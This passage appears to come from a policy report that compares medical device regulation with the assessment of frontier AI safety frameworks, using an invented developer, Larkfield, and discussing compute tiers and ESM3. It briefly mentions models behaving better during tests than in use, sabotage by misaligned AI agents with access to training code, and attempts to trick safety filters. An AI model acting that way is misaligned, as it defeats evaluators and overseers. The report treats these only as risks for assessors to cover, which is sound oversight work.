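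Before a trial for premarket approval starts, the FDA and the manufacturer agree on its endpoints, the outcomes that will show whether the device works and is safe. AI testing often lacks such an agreement. In the institute's hypothetical example, software guides a robotic arm that draws blood, and its developer sets out to show 98% accuracy at fifteen facilities with fifty patients each. If the trial showed 95%, the developer couldn't decide on its own that 95% was enough. An AI developer that writes its own capability thresholds can revise them after seeing the results, even if it has to publish the change.

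The 510(k) route has a known weakness called "predicate creep". Each device resembles the one before it, but after several generations the newest is far removed from the use that the FDA originally approved. AI developers use similar reasoning when they argue that a new model is close enough to the last one to need less testing, and the EU's Code of Practice lets developers skip independent evaluators if a model is similar to a safe one. An assessor should compare a new model with the last one that had a full evaluation, which may be several releases back.

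### Device documents and their counterparts

| Device document | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | The risks and models that the framework covers, plus the developer's usage rules | A general-purpose model has no single use to state |
| Risk class | Capability thresholds | Lawmakers write the device classes, while developers usually write their own thresholds |
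| Risk management file | Risk Report or Model Report | Experts have no agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Clinical evidence | Capability evaluations and tests of safeguards | Testers have no patients to follow and few real cases of the worst harms |
| Quality management system | Decision rights, named roles and internal reviews | Auditors have no widely accepted standard for severe AI risks to match ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers |
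| Notified body's certificate | None | No outside body has to approve a frontier model before release |
| Incident reports and safety updates | Incident reports to governments and regular Risk Reports | Harm may occur far from the developer, and nobody may trace it to the model |

A safety framework is closer to a quality management system than to the file on one device, because it describes how the company will handle every model it builds. The evidence about a particular model is in the Risk Report or Model Report. An assessor who reads only the framework is like an auditor who has read the procedures of Stitchline's manufacturer but not the evidence that Stitchline works.

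The gap over acceptable risk matters most for adequacy reviews. The MDR has general safety and performance requirements that every device must meet, and a notified body can check the manufacturer's file against them. An assessor working only from the developer's own framework has no independent standard of this kind. The federal minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would provide part of such a standard.

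### Where device assessment has failed

In March 2010, inspectors from the French regulator found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant manufacturer, had been using cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. By common estimates, about 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and examined its design file. Its auditors visited several times, but they normally gave notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. The documents described an acceptable product, and the notified body didn't test the implants PIP sold.

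Courts spent years deciding whether TÜV Rheinland should have done more. A German patient argued that it would have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or search business records. However, they had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

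An assessor of AI frameworks could easily make the same mistake. A developer's documents might describe a classifier that screens every request for help with weapons, even though engineers have switched it off for some customers. To find this out, the assessor would need to test the live product and choose for itself which logs to examine.

The MDR made unannounced audits compulsory, but the European Commission's proposal would weaken this safeguard. Notified bodies would visit unannounced only when they had a particular reason, could replace site visits with remote audits, and could carry out ordinary surveillance audits every two years if there were no safety issues. This would save manufacturers money, but a company that hides its misconduct as well as PIP did may never give its notified body a reason to visit unannounced.

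Tougher rules also created a backlog. Few notified bodies had the necessary designation when the MDR took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued only 1,990 certificates. An industry survey that year put the average wait at 13 to 18 months. By December 2025, the European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR, while the European industry had more than 38,000 companies. Many of those companies make only class I products and don't need a notified body, but the rest still far outnumber the bodies available.

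The Commission's evaluation found problems beyond the number of notified bodies. Member states took a long time to designate them, manufacturers sometimes submitted incomplete clinical evidence, and notified bodies applied the rules differently. Because essential products might otherwise have disappeared from the market, lawmakers have repeatedly extended the deadlines for older devices, which now run to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class.

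The Commission introduced another regulation in May 2026 to make conformity assessment more predictable, which MedTech Europe welcomed. The larger reform is moving slowly. In a progress report dated June 5 (EPR, *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*, 2026), the Council of the EU (2026) wrote that national delegations supported the reform's aims but needed more work before they could agree on a position. The unresolved issues include the finances of notified bodies and how to adapt the rules to AI-based devices, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*.

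AI regulators have the same problem on a smaller scale. Only about a dozen developers have published frameworks, so a few assessors could cover them all, but those assessors would need people who understand both frontier models and either biological weapons or computer security. The Illinois audits will start in January 2028 whether or not there are enough qualified auditors. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy reviews would wait until a licensed organisation had room for clients. This would avoid punishing developers for a shortage of reviewers but leave their frameworks unreviewed for longer.

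### The case for an approval gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature on the FDA. It concluded that foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies can build products on, are at least as complex as class III medical devices and more novel, and that their risks could be just as severe. Because these models spread across the whole economy, they could also do systemic damage that a medical device couldn't.

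The institute's main argument is that FDA approval gives manufacturers a strong reason to explain their technology to the regulator, because a high-risk product stays off the market until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective. Without an approval gate, outsiders have to show that a product is harmful after its release, usually with much less information. The FDA can also inspect a company's data, processes and systems, and it examines riskier and newer products more closely. This work takes a large organisation, and the FDA had about 18,000 employees in 2022 and a budget of around $8 billion in 2023, roughly half of it from industry fees.

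For AI, the institute recommends a gate just before a developer makes a foundation model widely available, with further checks by existing regulators on high-risk uses. It accepts that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Regulators would begin with documentation, outside audits and exploratory evidence, and would set firmer requirements as they learned. The FDA developed in a similar way. A 1906 law banned the sale of adulterated and mislabelled drugs across state lines, but compulsory review before sale came only in 1938, after an untested solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Manufacturers didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962.

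The report describes several limitations of the FDA. The agency checks whether a product safely does what its manufacturer claims, but is weaker on structural problems such as discrimination. Multi-stage clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies, and in new fields the agency sometimes relies on experts from the industry it regulates. The institute's finding that oversight of OpenAI's GPT-4 lagged behind the FDA's in every respect is also dated, because it was made in 2023, before the European Commission and several American states had their present powers over frontier developers.

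### Why approval fits frontier AI poorly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is more cautious. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Companies test more thoroughly when the regulator can refuse approval, and the regulator needs the test results to make a sound decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable company needs to stay on good terms with the regulator. The same incentive could plausibly work on AI developers, since they depend on a steady stream of new models.

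The other conditions are harder to reproduce. A drug is a particular molecule, and thousands of patients can take the same one. But a company can train an AI model further on new data or connect it to tools that make it more capable. Regulators would have to decide when these changes produce a new product. They would also find it harder to combine safety data, because an incident with one version may reveal little about another.

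Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper problem in measuring the risk. Drug regulators know many of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common they are. Nobody knows whether anyone can assign useful probabilities to the worst outcomes from frontier AI, and there may be some that nobody has thought of yet. Adversarial testing helps, but testers tend to look for problems they can already imagine. For example, banks and regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in ordinary use.

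Requiring approval at the point of sale may also be too late for AI. A drug that never reaches the market usually harms nobody, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model, or a rival could build a similar one. Regulators might therefore need to approve large training runs or the data centres where they take place. Even then, developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and any resulting harm could cross borders.

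Finally, an approval system has to keep track of many organisations. Only a few companies can currently afford to train the largest models, and their enormous use of computing power makes them easier to detect. Cheaper training could bring in smaller developers with fewer resources for safety work. Companies that build products on a model can also change its risks, but they often lack the expertise and access to test it properly.

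Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the most serious of these obstacles. They leave open the possibility of approval later, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop and lighter AI rules could teach regulators a great deal. Their disagreement with the Ada Lovelace Institute is partly about timing. The institute would require approval early and use the process to develop better tests, whereas Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for effective approval exist yet. They also acknowledge that waiting is dangerous, because the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to apply the lessons.

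### Which objections apply to framework assessment

An assessor who reviews a safety framework doesn't need the power to block a release, which removes some of these difficulties. The problem of defining the product mainly affects licensing, because a licensing agency has to decide whether each altered model needs a new licence. A framework assessor starts with a particular document and the company that wrote it, but still has to check that the framework specifies when an altered model needs new tests.

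The danger of theft before release is one reason to assess frameworks, which can cover security and internal use as well as public products. A reviewer could object to Larkfield's locked server room and password policy long before Larkfield was ready to apply for a licence.

An assessment can still be useful even though the number of organisations involved limits what it can cover. California can hold large developers to their frameworks without finding every small laboratory. But a favourable review of Larkfield wouldn't extend to a company that removes the safeguards from a Larkfield model, or to a foreign developer with no framework. So an assessor can judge how much risk Larkfield adds, but can't promise that the public is safe from models like Larkfield's.

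Deep uncertainty about harm is as serious a problem for an adequacy review as for licensing. A reviewer who has to decide whether a framework would keep risk acceptably low needs the same evidence that a licensing agency lacks, even though the reviewer has no power to refuse a licence. A compliance review largely avoids this problem, because an auditor can establish whether Larkfield tested its filter for fourteen days or four even if nobody knows how much risk the other ten days would have removed.

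Carpenter and Ezell are also concerned that outsiders may not know which tests have taken place, and compliance reviews are more vulnerable to this problem. American drug companies have to notify the FDA before they test a new drug on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. An AI developer can test a model privately and leave an unwelcome result out of its report. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete studies once a drug is on the market. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. The FDA at least had a list of those commitments, whereas an assessor who relies on a developer's own account of its testing may not know that anything is missing.

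## Defining the object of assessment when a model has no fixed intended use

An assessor can notice that something is missing from a file only if it knows what the file should cover. The manufacturer of a medical device settles this by stating the device's intended use. A general-purpose model has no such statement, or one so broad that it rules out almost nothing, so the assessor of a safety framework has to define the object of assessment another way.

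The stated use of Stitchline, the invented wound app, is to help nurses with adults who have had abdominal surgery. The engineers therefore look for hazards such as a badly lit photograph of an abdominal scar, but they don't have to study burns. They write the app's report for a trained nurse, who needs fewer explanations and warnings than a patient would. The clinical study has to include adults who have had this surgery, but not children. The certificate covers only the stated use, so a hospital that uses Stitchline on a child's burn can't rely on the notified body's approval.

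### The legal definitions

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a device's "intended purpose" is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. Several other definitions depend on this one. A device's performance is its ability to achieve that purpose. The benefit-risk determination covers use for that purpose, and the clinical evaluation checks that the device is safe when used that way. The regulation's first general safety requirement is that a device must suit its intended purpose under normal conditions of use. Manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but they identify it by comparison with the use they have stated.

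A product's purpose even determines whether it is a medical device. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two identical wooden sticks. The one sold for ice lollies is a food accessory, while the one sold for examining mouths is a medical device. Australia's regulator, the TGA, also takes the purpose from the manufacturer's instructions and advertising.

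The AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose in much the same way, as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation are the evidence for it. The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

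The Act defines a general-purpose AI model, by contrast, as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other systems. The definition doesn't include an intended purpose, and the duties in Article 55 for the most capable models don't depend on one.

### One model in three roles

Suppose that people use a single model from Larkfield, the invented AI developer, in three ways.

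Larkfield offers the model to the public as a chat assistant, with a line under every answer saying that it isn't medical advice. A man recovering from surgery sends the assistant a photograph of his wound, and it replies that the wound is healing normally. The assistant is probably still not a medical device in the EU. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that such disclaimers are enough to keep general chatbots outside the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), because they make the company's intention explicit. Krook relies partly on *Brain Products*, a 2012 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court held that a product doesn't need certification as a medical device if its manufacturer didn't design it for medical purposes, even if people can use it for them.

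Marsfeldt and colleagues are slightly less confident that a disclaimer settles a chatbot's legal status. They think an occasional reply that sounds like a doctor's doesn't change that status, but a regulator may reassess it if replies repeatedly contradict the chatbot's stated purpose. They also report that none of the 1,055 customised health chatbots available in September 2024 was approved as a medical device in the EU, US or Australia, although 59% posed as medical experts.

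Next, Stitchline's manufacturer licenses the same model, builds its app on it and sells the app as diagnostic support. The photograph and the answer could be the same as in the chat assistant, but the manufacturer now needs a risk file, clinical evidence and a notified body's certificate.

Finally, someone tries to use the chat assistant to help make a biological weapon. Larkfield's usage rules forbid this, and no advertisement or instruction mentions it.

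A statement of intended use properly covers only one of these three roles, the diagnostic app. It covers the chat assistant as a tool for general conversation, but not its answer about the wound. It doesn't cover help with the weapon at all, because a developer doesn't intend a use that it forbids. Yet help with weapons is one of the main dangers that safety frameworks address. Sabotage by a misaligned model fits the concept of intended use even less well, because it can happen without any user asking for it.

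### What British regulators found

Medical device regulators have the same difficulty with much narrower products. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a programme called the AI Airlock to see how existing device rules work for new AI products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the agency chose seven candidates from 51 applications.

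On February 5, 2026, two of them took part in a workshop on intended purpose, a structured roundtable discussion that the agency called a simulation. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* lists participants from industry, clinical practice, universities, the National Health Service and the agency itself, along with AI specialists and patient representatives, but doesn't give the total number.

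Both products use large language models. TORTUS transcribes a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, and its manufacturer has certified it as a low-risk Class I device. The participants had to work out when such a note stops being documentation and starts to support a diagnosis. That change could move TORTUS into Class IIa, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort*. The other product, Nu, is a health coach that Numan offers as a wellness tool, not a medical device. Numan plans to add personalised explanations of blood tests.

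The participants had four tasks:

- find wording that separates medical from non-medical AI
- decide what evidence can support a statement of intended purpose
- identify early signs that a product is outgrowing its purpose
- test controls on changes in performance and on use outside the stated purpose

They found that wording alone couldn't settle whether a product counts as a device. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day sounds like a lifestyle tip, but they thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They were more inclined to treat a product as a device if it told users "You have this disease" than if it said "You may have this disease". They also found the current rules unclear on whether telling someone they are anaemic, as opposed to low in iron, counts as a direct diagnosis.

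The participants wanted nearly the opposite of the law on disclaimers that Krook describes. They thought a product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a medical device, whatever the manufacturer says it intended. They also wanted technical guardrails, such as blocking diagnostic answers in a tool that isn't meant for clinicians. But a health app with strict guardrails may lose its users to a general assistant without them, so the participants recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would be hard to enforce, given how much trouble they had defining medical advice.

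Another of their suggestions is easier to apply to frontier models. A company whose product is close to the boundary could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how the company keeps it from gradually becoming one.

These are the opinions of one group of participants, and the MHRA did not adopt them as policy. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) adds some measurements, although TORTUS's manufacturer ran the tests and wrote up the results. The company measured how much of the text in its notes went beyond the product's intended purpose, for example because the model had invented clinical details. In virtual tests, a guardrail that removes invented content cut this share from 2.2% of text passages to 0.3%, a reduction of more than four-fifths. In notes from real consultations, the share fell from 2.9% to 1.3%,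 a reduction of a little over half.

The MHRA concluded from its AI Airlock programme that products built on language models may go beyond their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails, and it recommended new guidance on how to define that purpose. The programme's third phase began in October 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

### Reasoning backward from uses and hazards

In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose changing the order of risk management. In the usual procedure, which they call "forward-walking", a manufacturer states a device's intended use, estimates the risks of that use, reduces them and monitors the device after sale.

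Their example is a hypothetical tool, built on a language model, that reads chest X-rays and patient records. General practitioners use it to decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. It isn't for emergencies or for decisions about follow-up treatment. The procedure breaks down in three places.

1. A doctor asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess. It answers, and in practice it has become a tool for lung disease in general.
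2. The developer discovers that the tool sometimes invents symptoms. Further training can penalise obvious falsehoods, but it is much less effective against symptoms that would be perfectly plausible in a different patient. The developer can't estimate how often this will cause harm, so it may treat every invention as a worst case or dismiss them all as minor.
3. New uses keep appearing after release. A monitoring system that looks for malfunctions and serious injuries may miss them, because nothing has visibly broken.

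Onitiu and colleagues propose that the developer start with what the model can do in a type of task, such as answering questions, and ask which uses could follow. The developer then works out which questions the tool can safely handle, how users need to phrase them, which errors remain after safeguards, and which risks it can manage only by monitoring the tool in use. It writes the intended use from these answers and revises that description as it learns more. This process would supplement the MDR's procedure without replacing any of its stages.

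The paper applies the method to an imaginary product and doesn't show that a manufacturer could follow the method at reasonable cost. Onitiu and colleagues also acknowledge that a company adapting someone else's model would need technical information from the original developer. Stitchline's manufacturer could reason backward carefully and still not know how Larkfield had trained the model.

A published response questioned how new the problem is, since doctors already use drugs and devices in ways the manufacturer never stated, and regulators have long had to decide how far to hold the manufacturer responsible. The response accepted that language models blur the line between what a product can do and what it is for. But it doubted that anyone could separate foreseeable uses from actual ones in a principled way, and warned that trying to anticipate them all could make regulation unworkable.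 It also pointed out that hospitals can often see how people use a tool better than manufacturers can, and that the proposal would give manufacturers more influence over their own regulation.

The last objection applies strongly to frontier AI, where developers already write their own frameworks. If Larkfield alone decides which uses are foreseeable, it can leave out an inconvenient one. An assessor therefore needs its own way of defining what it is assessing, and there are four main candidates.

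### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold lets the assessor judge a model by what it can do, without knowing who will use it or why. This works well for weapons, because testers can measure whether a model gives significant help to a person with basic training even though no developer would list weapon-making as an intended use. The assessor can then determine whether the model has reached the level at which the developer promised stronger safeguards, before the model is released outside the company.

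This conclusion is about ability, which is only part of the risk. A very capable model behind a good filter may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download and run without safeguards. Onitiu and colleagues make a similar point about Med-PaLM, a Google model that clinicians and others evaluated on its answers to medical questions. Good answers to exam questions are weak evidence that a model will help with a real patient whose symptoms don't match the textbook.

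Thresholds also don't cover any danger that the developer hasn't listed. Larkfield has only one threshold, for biological weapons, so an assessor who relied on it would not assess the risk of cyberattacks. The assessor would also miss the wrong answer about a wound, because a model can make that mistake without having a dangerous level of ability.

### Reasonably foreseeable use and misuse

An assessor can also start from what people are likely to do with the model, whatever the developer says it is for. Any company with a popular assistant can foresee that people will ask it about health problems, such as a wound, and a disclaimer doesn't make that less likely. The assessor can then judge whether the developer has identified the obvious uses and prepared for each of them.

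The published response to Onitiu and colleagues is right that a complete list is impossible for a general-purpose model, but an assessor of a safety framework doesn't need one. The assessor can start with the few severe harms the framework is supposed to prevent and work backward to the ways someone could cause them. For biological weapons, these might include asking the assistant directly, spreading harmless-looking questions over several accounts, or stealing the login of a customer with fewer restrictions. Reports of incidents at other developers can supply routes that Larkfield left out.

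Records of ordinary use are a poor guide to which routes matter most. TORTUS's second guardrail blocks instructions that conflict with the product's purpose. It worked in virtual tests full of deliberate attacks but made little difference in real consultations, probably because clinicians rarely attack their own note-taking software. That is reassuring for TORTUS but would be much less so for Larkfield, because one successful attempt among many millions of harmless conversations could cause a catastrophe.

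The main gap is uses that nobody has thought of, such as a new kind of attack or an unexpected combination with another system. A developer can truthfully say afterwards that it didn't foresee the use, and an assessor who worked from the developer's list of expected uses will have missed it too.

### A specified deployment configuration

A deployment configuration is a particular version of a model together with its standing instructions, its tools, its safeguards and the people who may use it. Of the four candidates, it is the most like a medical device, because testers can run it repeatedly and record the results. The assessor can conclude, for example, that with its weapons filter on, Larkfield's public assistant refused nearly all of a set of dangerous requests.

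Medical regulation suggests that assessors can evaluate a specific use of a general-purpose model. Marsfeldt and colleagues describe Prof. Valmed, the first chatbot to obtain a Class IIb certificate for supporting diagnosis and treatment. It retrieves information from a controlled database, so its developer can trace answers to their sources. Marsfeldt and colleagues know of no purely generative chatbot that has obtained device certification. The language model underlying Prof. Valmed may be capable of far more than its certified use, but the certificate covers only that use.

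A finding about one configuration may not hold for another. Larkfield's business customers write their own instructions and connect the model to their own tools, and some may have permission to use it without the filter. The developer also has an incentive to offer its safest configuration for testing. The assessor should therefore choose which configurations to test, and include the one with the weakest safeguards and the widest access to tools, even if few people use it.

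Configurations also change. New standing instructions can alter a model's behaviour even when the model itself is the same, and Carpenter and Ezell's question of when an altered model becomes a new product has no settled answer. Users' behaviour can change too. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that clinicians who found TORTUS accurate would stop checking its notes, which could weaken a safeguard without any change to the software. If Larkfield relies on its engineers to approve each action of an AI agent, the assessor should find out whether the engineers still read what they approve.

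### The whole organisation

Some dangers arise before there is a product to test. Larkfield's engineers may give an unreleased model access to the company's training code, or a thief may copy the model's weights months before launch. To cover these cases, the assessor has to treat the company itself as the object of assessment, including the models that only its staff use. The assessor can then judge whether the company has working procedures for testing, security and decisions across all its models.

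Of the four candidates, this one most closely matches a safety framework. It is also the only one that can cover Anthropic's statement about its automated-research threshold, which was based on the company's overall progress rather than on any one model.

A well-run company can still release a dangerous model, and a dishonest one can have good paperwork, as the implant manufacturer PIP did. An assessor who examines procedures therefore has to trace some of them through to a model in use and check the result.

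The assessor also has to decide where to draw the organisation's boundary. A contractor that runs Larkfield's data centre belongs inside it, because the contractor can expose the weights as easily as Larkfield can. Stitchline's manufacturer is outside it, because Larkfield doesn't control how the app is designed or sold. A company that has retrained a Larkfield model for its own purposes is also outside, although the assessor can still ask whether Larkfield should have foreseen the retraining when it handed over the weights.

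### A scope statement

An assessor can combine the four. The organisation sets the outer boundary, and the capability thresholds show which models need the closest attention. Within that boundary, the assessor names the configurations it tested and the kinds of misuse it tried. It should also list what it left out and why, much as a Disqualification Statement would. Otherwise, a reader might take a favourable report on weapons as evidence that the assistant gives good medical advice.

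For Larkfield, the assessor might write the following.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Larkfield and the contractor that runs its data centre, from January 1 to June 30, 2027, under the third version of Larkfield's safety framework |
| Models | The model that Larkfield released on February 1, 2027, and every unreleased model that its staff used during the period |
| Severe harms | Help with biological weapons, theft of model weights, and sabotage by AI agents inside the company. Larkfield's framework covers only the first two; the assessor added sabotage because the company gives agents access to its training code. |
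| Configuration A | The public chat assistant, with the weapons filter on and web search available, open to any adult |
| Configuration B | The version for approved biology laboratories, with the filter off and the laboratory's own tools connected |
| Configuration C | The internal coding agent, with no filter and with access to training code, for Larkfield's engineers |
| Misuse considered | Direct requests, questions spread over several accounts, attempts to trick the filter, and use of a laboratory's stolen login |
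| Left out: medical answers | The assessor did not test their accuracy. People will foreseeably rely on them despite Larkfield's disclaimer, so their absence from this assessment is not evidence that they are safe. |
| Left out: other companies' products | Stitchline and other products built on the model need their own assessment, because Larkfield does not control their design or their stated use. |
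| Left out: altered copies | The findings do not apply to a model that someone outside Larkfield has retrained or is running without Larkfield's safeguards. |
| Changes that require a new review | A new model version, a new tool, a weaker filter, a new group of users, or evidence that people regularly use the model to cause a severe harm by a route not listed here |

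## Setting the risk tier and matching the depth of review to it

A risk tier determines which developers undergo review, how strict the review is and who carries it out. California has two tiers. Any company that trains a large enough model must publish a short report with each release, but only companies that also have high revenue must write and follow a safety framework. Illinois requires an annual outside audit for the same upper tier. Placing a developer in too high a tier wastes scarce experts' time, while placing it too low may leave a dangerous model without outside review.

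Lawmakers and developers currently base tiers on training compute, revenue or the capability levels in developers' own frameworks.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, 2025). California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26. New York also requires the compute to have cost more than $100 million, as Levi and colleagues note.

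Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without testing anything dangerous. But it measures what went into the model and only roughly predicts what the model can do. European law allows for this. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

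Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry developers could game the threshold by stopping just short of it. A developer can also start from a model that another company has already trained. California's law counts the original training run and any later changes, but Lawfare sees a problem whether or not that includes the first company's compute. If it does, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting the open model Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer nearly the best capabilities available with little oversight.

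Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't find out that figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. This is a weak safety test because removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute.

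Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those later models will be ordinary for their time. Better training methods will also let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and some of those models will fall below the threshold.

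Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but the Legislature decides. Under the law, the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Those are good reasons to keep using compute, even though a measure of capability would reflect the danger more directly.

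### Revenue

All three states call a developer "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that California combined the two thresholds to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies. California lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits, to address opposition to the bill, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

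Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab with billions of dollars from investors but no products could train the world's most capable model and still count as small. A company might also try to structure its business so that no single entity earns enough to count as large, although including affiliates' revenue makes this harder.

Only inflation erodes the threshold, so it goes out of date slowly, but a company's tier can lag behind its revenue. Suppose a start-up's revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in March. It becomes a large developer only in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a new large developer in Illinois has another 90 days before the audit duty begins, so the start-up would not have to hire an auditor until the end of March 2028, a year after it passed the threshold.

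### The developer's own capability levels

Capability levels, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, measure the danger much more directly. They are also the easiest of these measures for a developer to influence, because it can set a high threshold, test the model half-heartedly or reword the definition as the model approaches the threshold. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds but doesn't specify where they should be.

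Risk tiers also differ between companies. OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity threshold and Anthropic's policy doesn't, so the same model could be in OpenAI's top cyber tier and have none under Anthropic's policy.

A well-written capability level should stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because helping a novice make a weapon will be as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026. The tests used to measure it become outdated much sooner, because once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

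*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This relative threshold rises as the state of the art advances, but someone has to rank the models, and a developer can't be sure before training where its model will place.

### One model in several tiers

Larkfield, the invented developer, had revenue of $2 billion last year and now trains a smaller model alongside its largest ones. Training the smaller model takes 4 × 10^25 operations, and the model reaches Larkfield's threshold for help with biological weapons. Larkfield offers it as a general chat assistant, and the maker of the wound app Stitchline builds it into the app.

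| Basis | Where the model falls | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, EU | Four times the threshold | The law presumes systemic risk, so the duties in Article 55 apply and the Commission supervises |
| Compute, US states | Less than half the threshold | It isn't a frontier model |
| Revenue | Four times the threshold | Larkfield is a large developer because of its bigger models, but the framework that state law requires can leave this one out |
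| Larkfield's capability levels | At the threshold for biological weapons | Larkfield must apply its strictest safeguards |
| Intended use | General conversation, or wound assessment in Stitchline | The assistant has no device class, while the app is in class IIb |

An auditor in Illinois could therefore complete its annual review of Larkfield without examining a model that Larkfield considers dangerous. The notified body would look closely at the app, but only at how well it assesses wounds.

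### ESM3, a model that fits no tier

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. A scientist enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, describes in *ESM3* using the model to create a new fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known one. The same kind of ability might help someone design a pathogen.

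*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about a ninth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The states' revenue test doesn't apply, because it covers only companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold. EvolutionaryScale presents ESM3 as a tool for scientists, so it has no medical device class either. The company has a responsible development framework and promises to evaluate risks before public deployment, but the framework's four core principles don't include capability levels.

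In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine whether European law could cover ESM3 anyway. The main obstacle is that the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if it counts as general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the usual test, which is more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, and although a user can include a keyword for a protein's function in the prompt, this is much more limited than conversation.

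The Act itself is less clear. One recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, are general enough, and ESM3 passes that test. The Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models also mention biological sequences as an input or output type. Because its guidelines aren't binding, the Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term solution, preferably combined with new guidelines. Amending the Act to remove the generality requirement for designation would be more reliable but slower.

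Their evidence of danger is modest. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and concluded that ESM3 could make four of them easier, but they relied on its documentation and their own judgement, without laboratory tests. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The evidence justifies an outside review of ESM3, but not placing it in the strictest tier.

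Qureshi and colleagues also attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version of ESM3, but the figure is for the largest. The mistake matters because the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the one that anyone can download. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to a model's parameters and its training data, so even if the small version had seen as much data as the large one, it would have needed only about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, below the Commission's lowest threshold. The larger versions are available only through EvolutionaryScale's service, with safety filtering. An assessor who ranked the versions by compute would therefore focus on the ones with the most protection.

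### How OpenAI and Anthropic classified their own models

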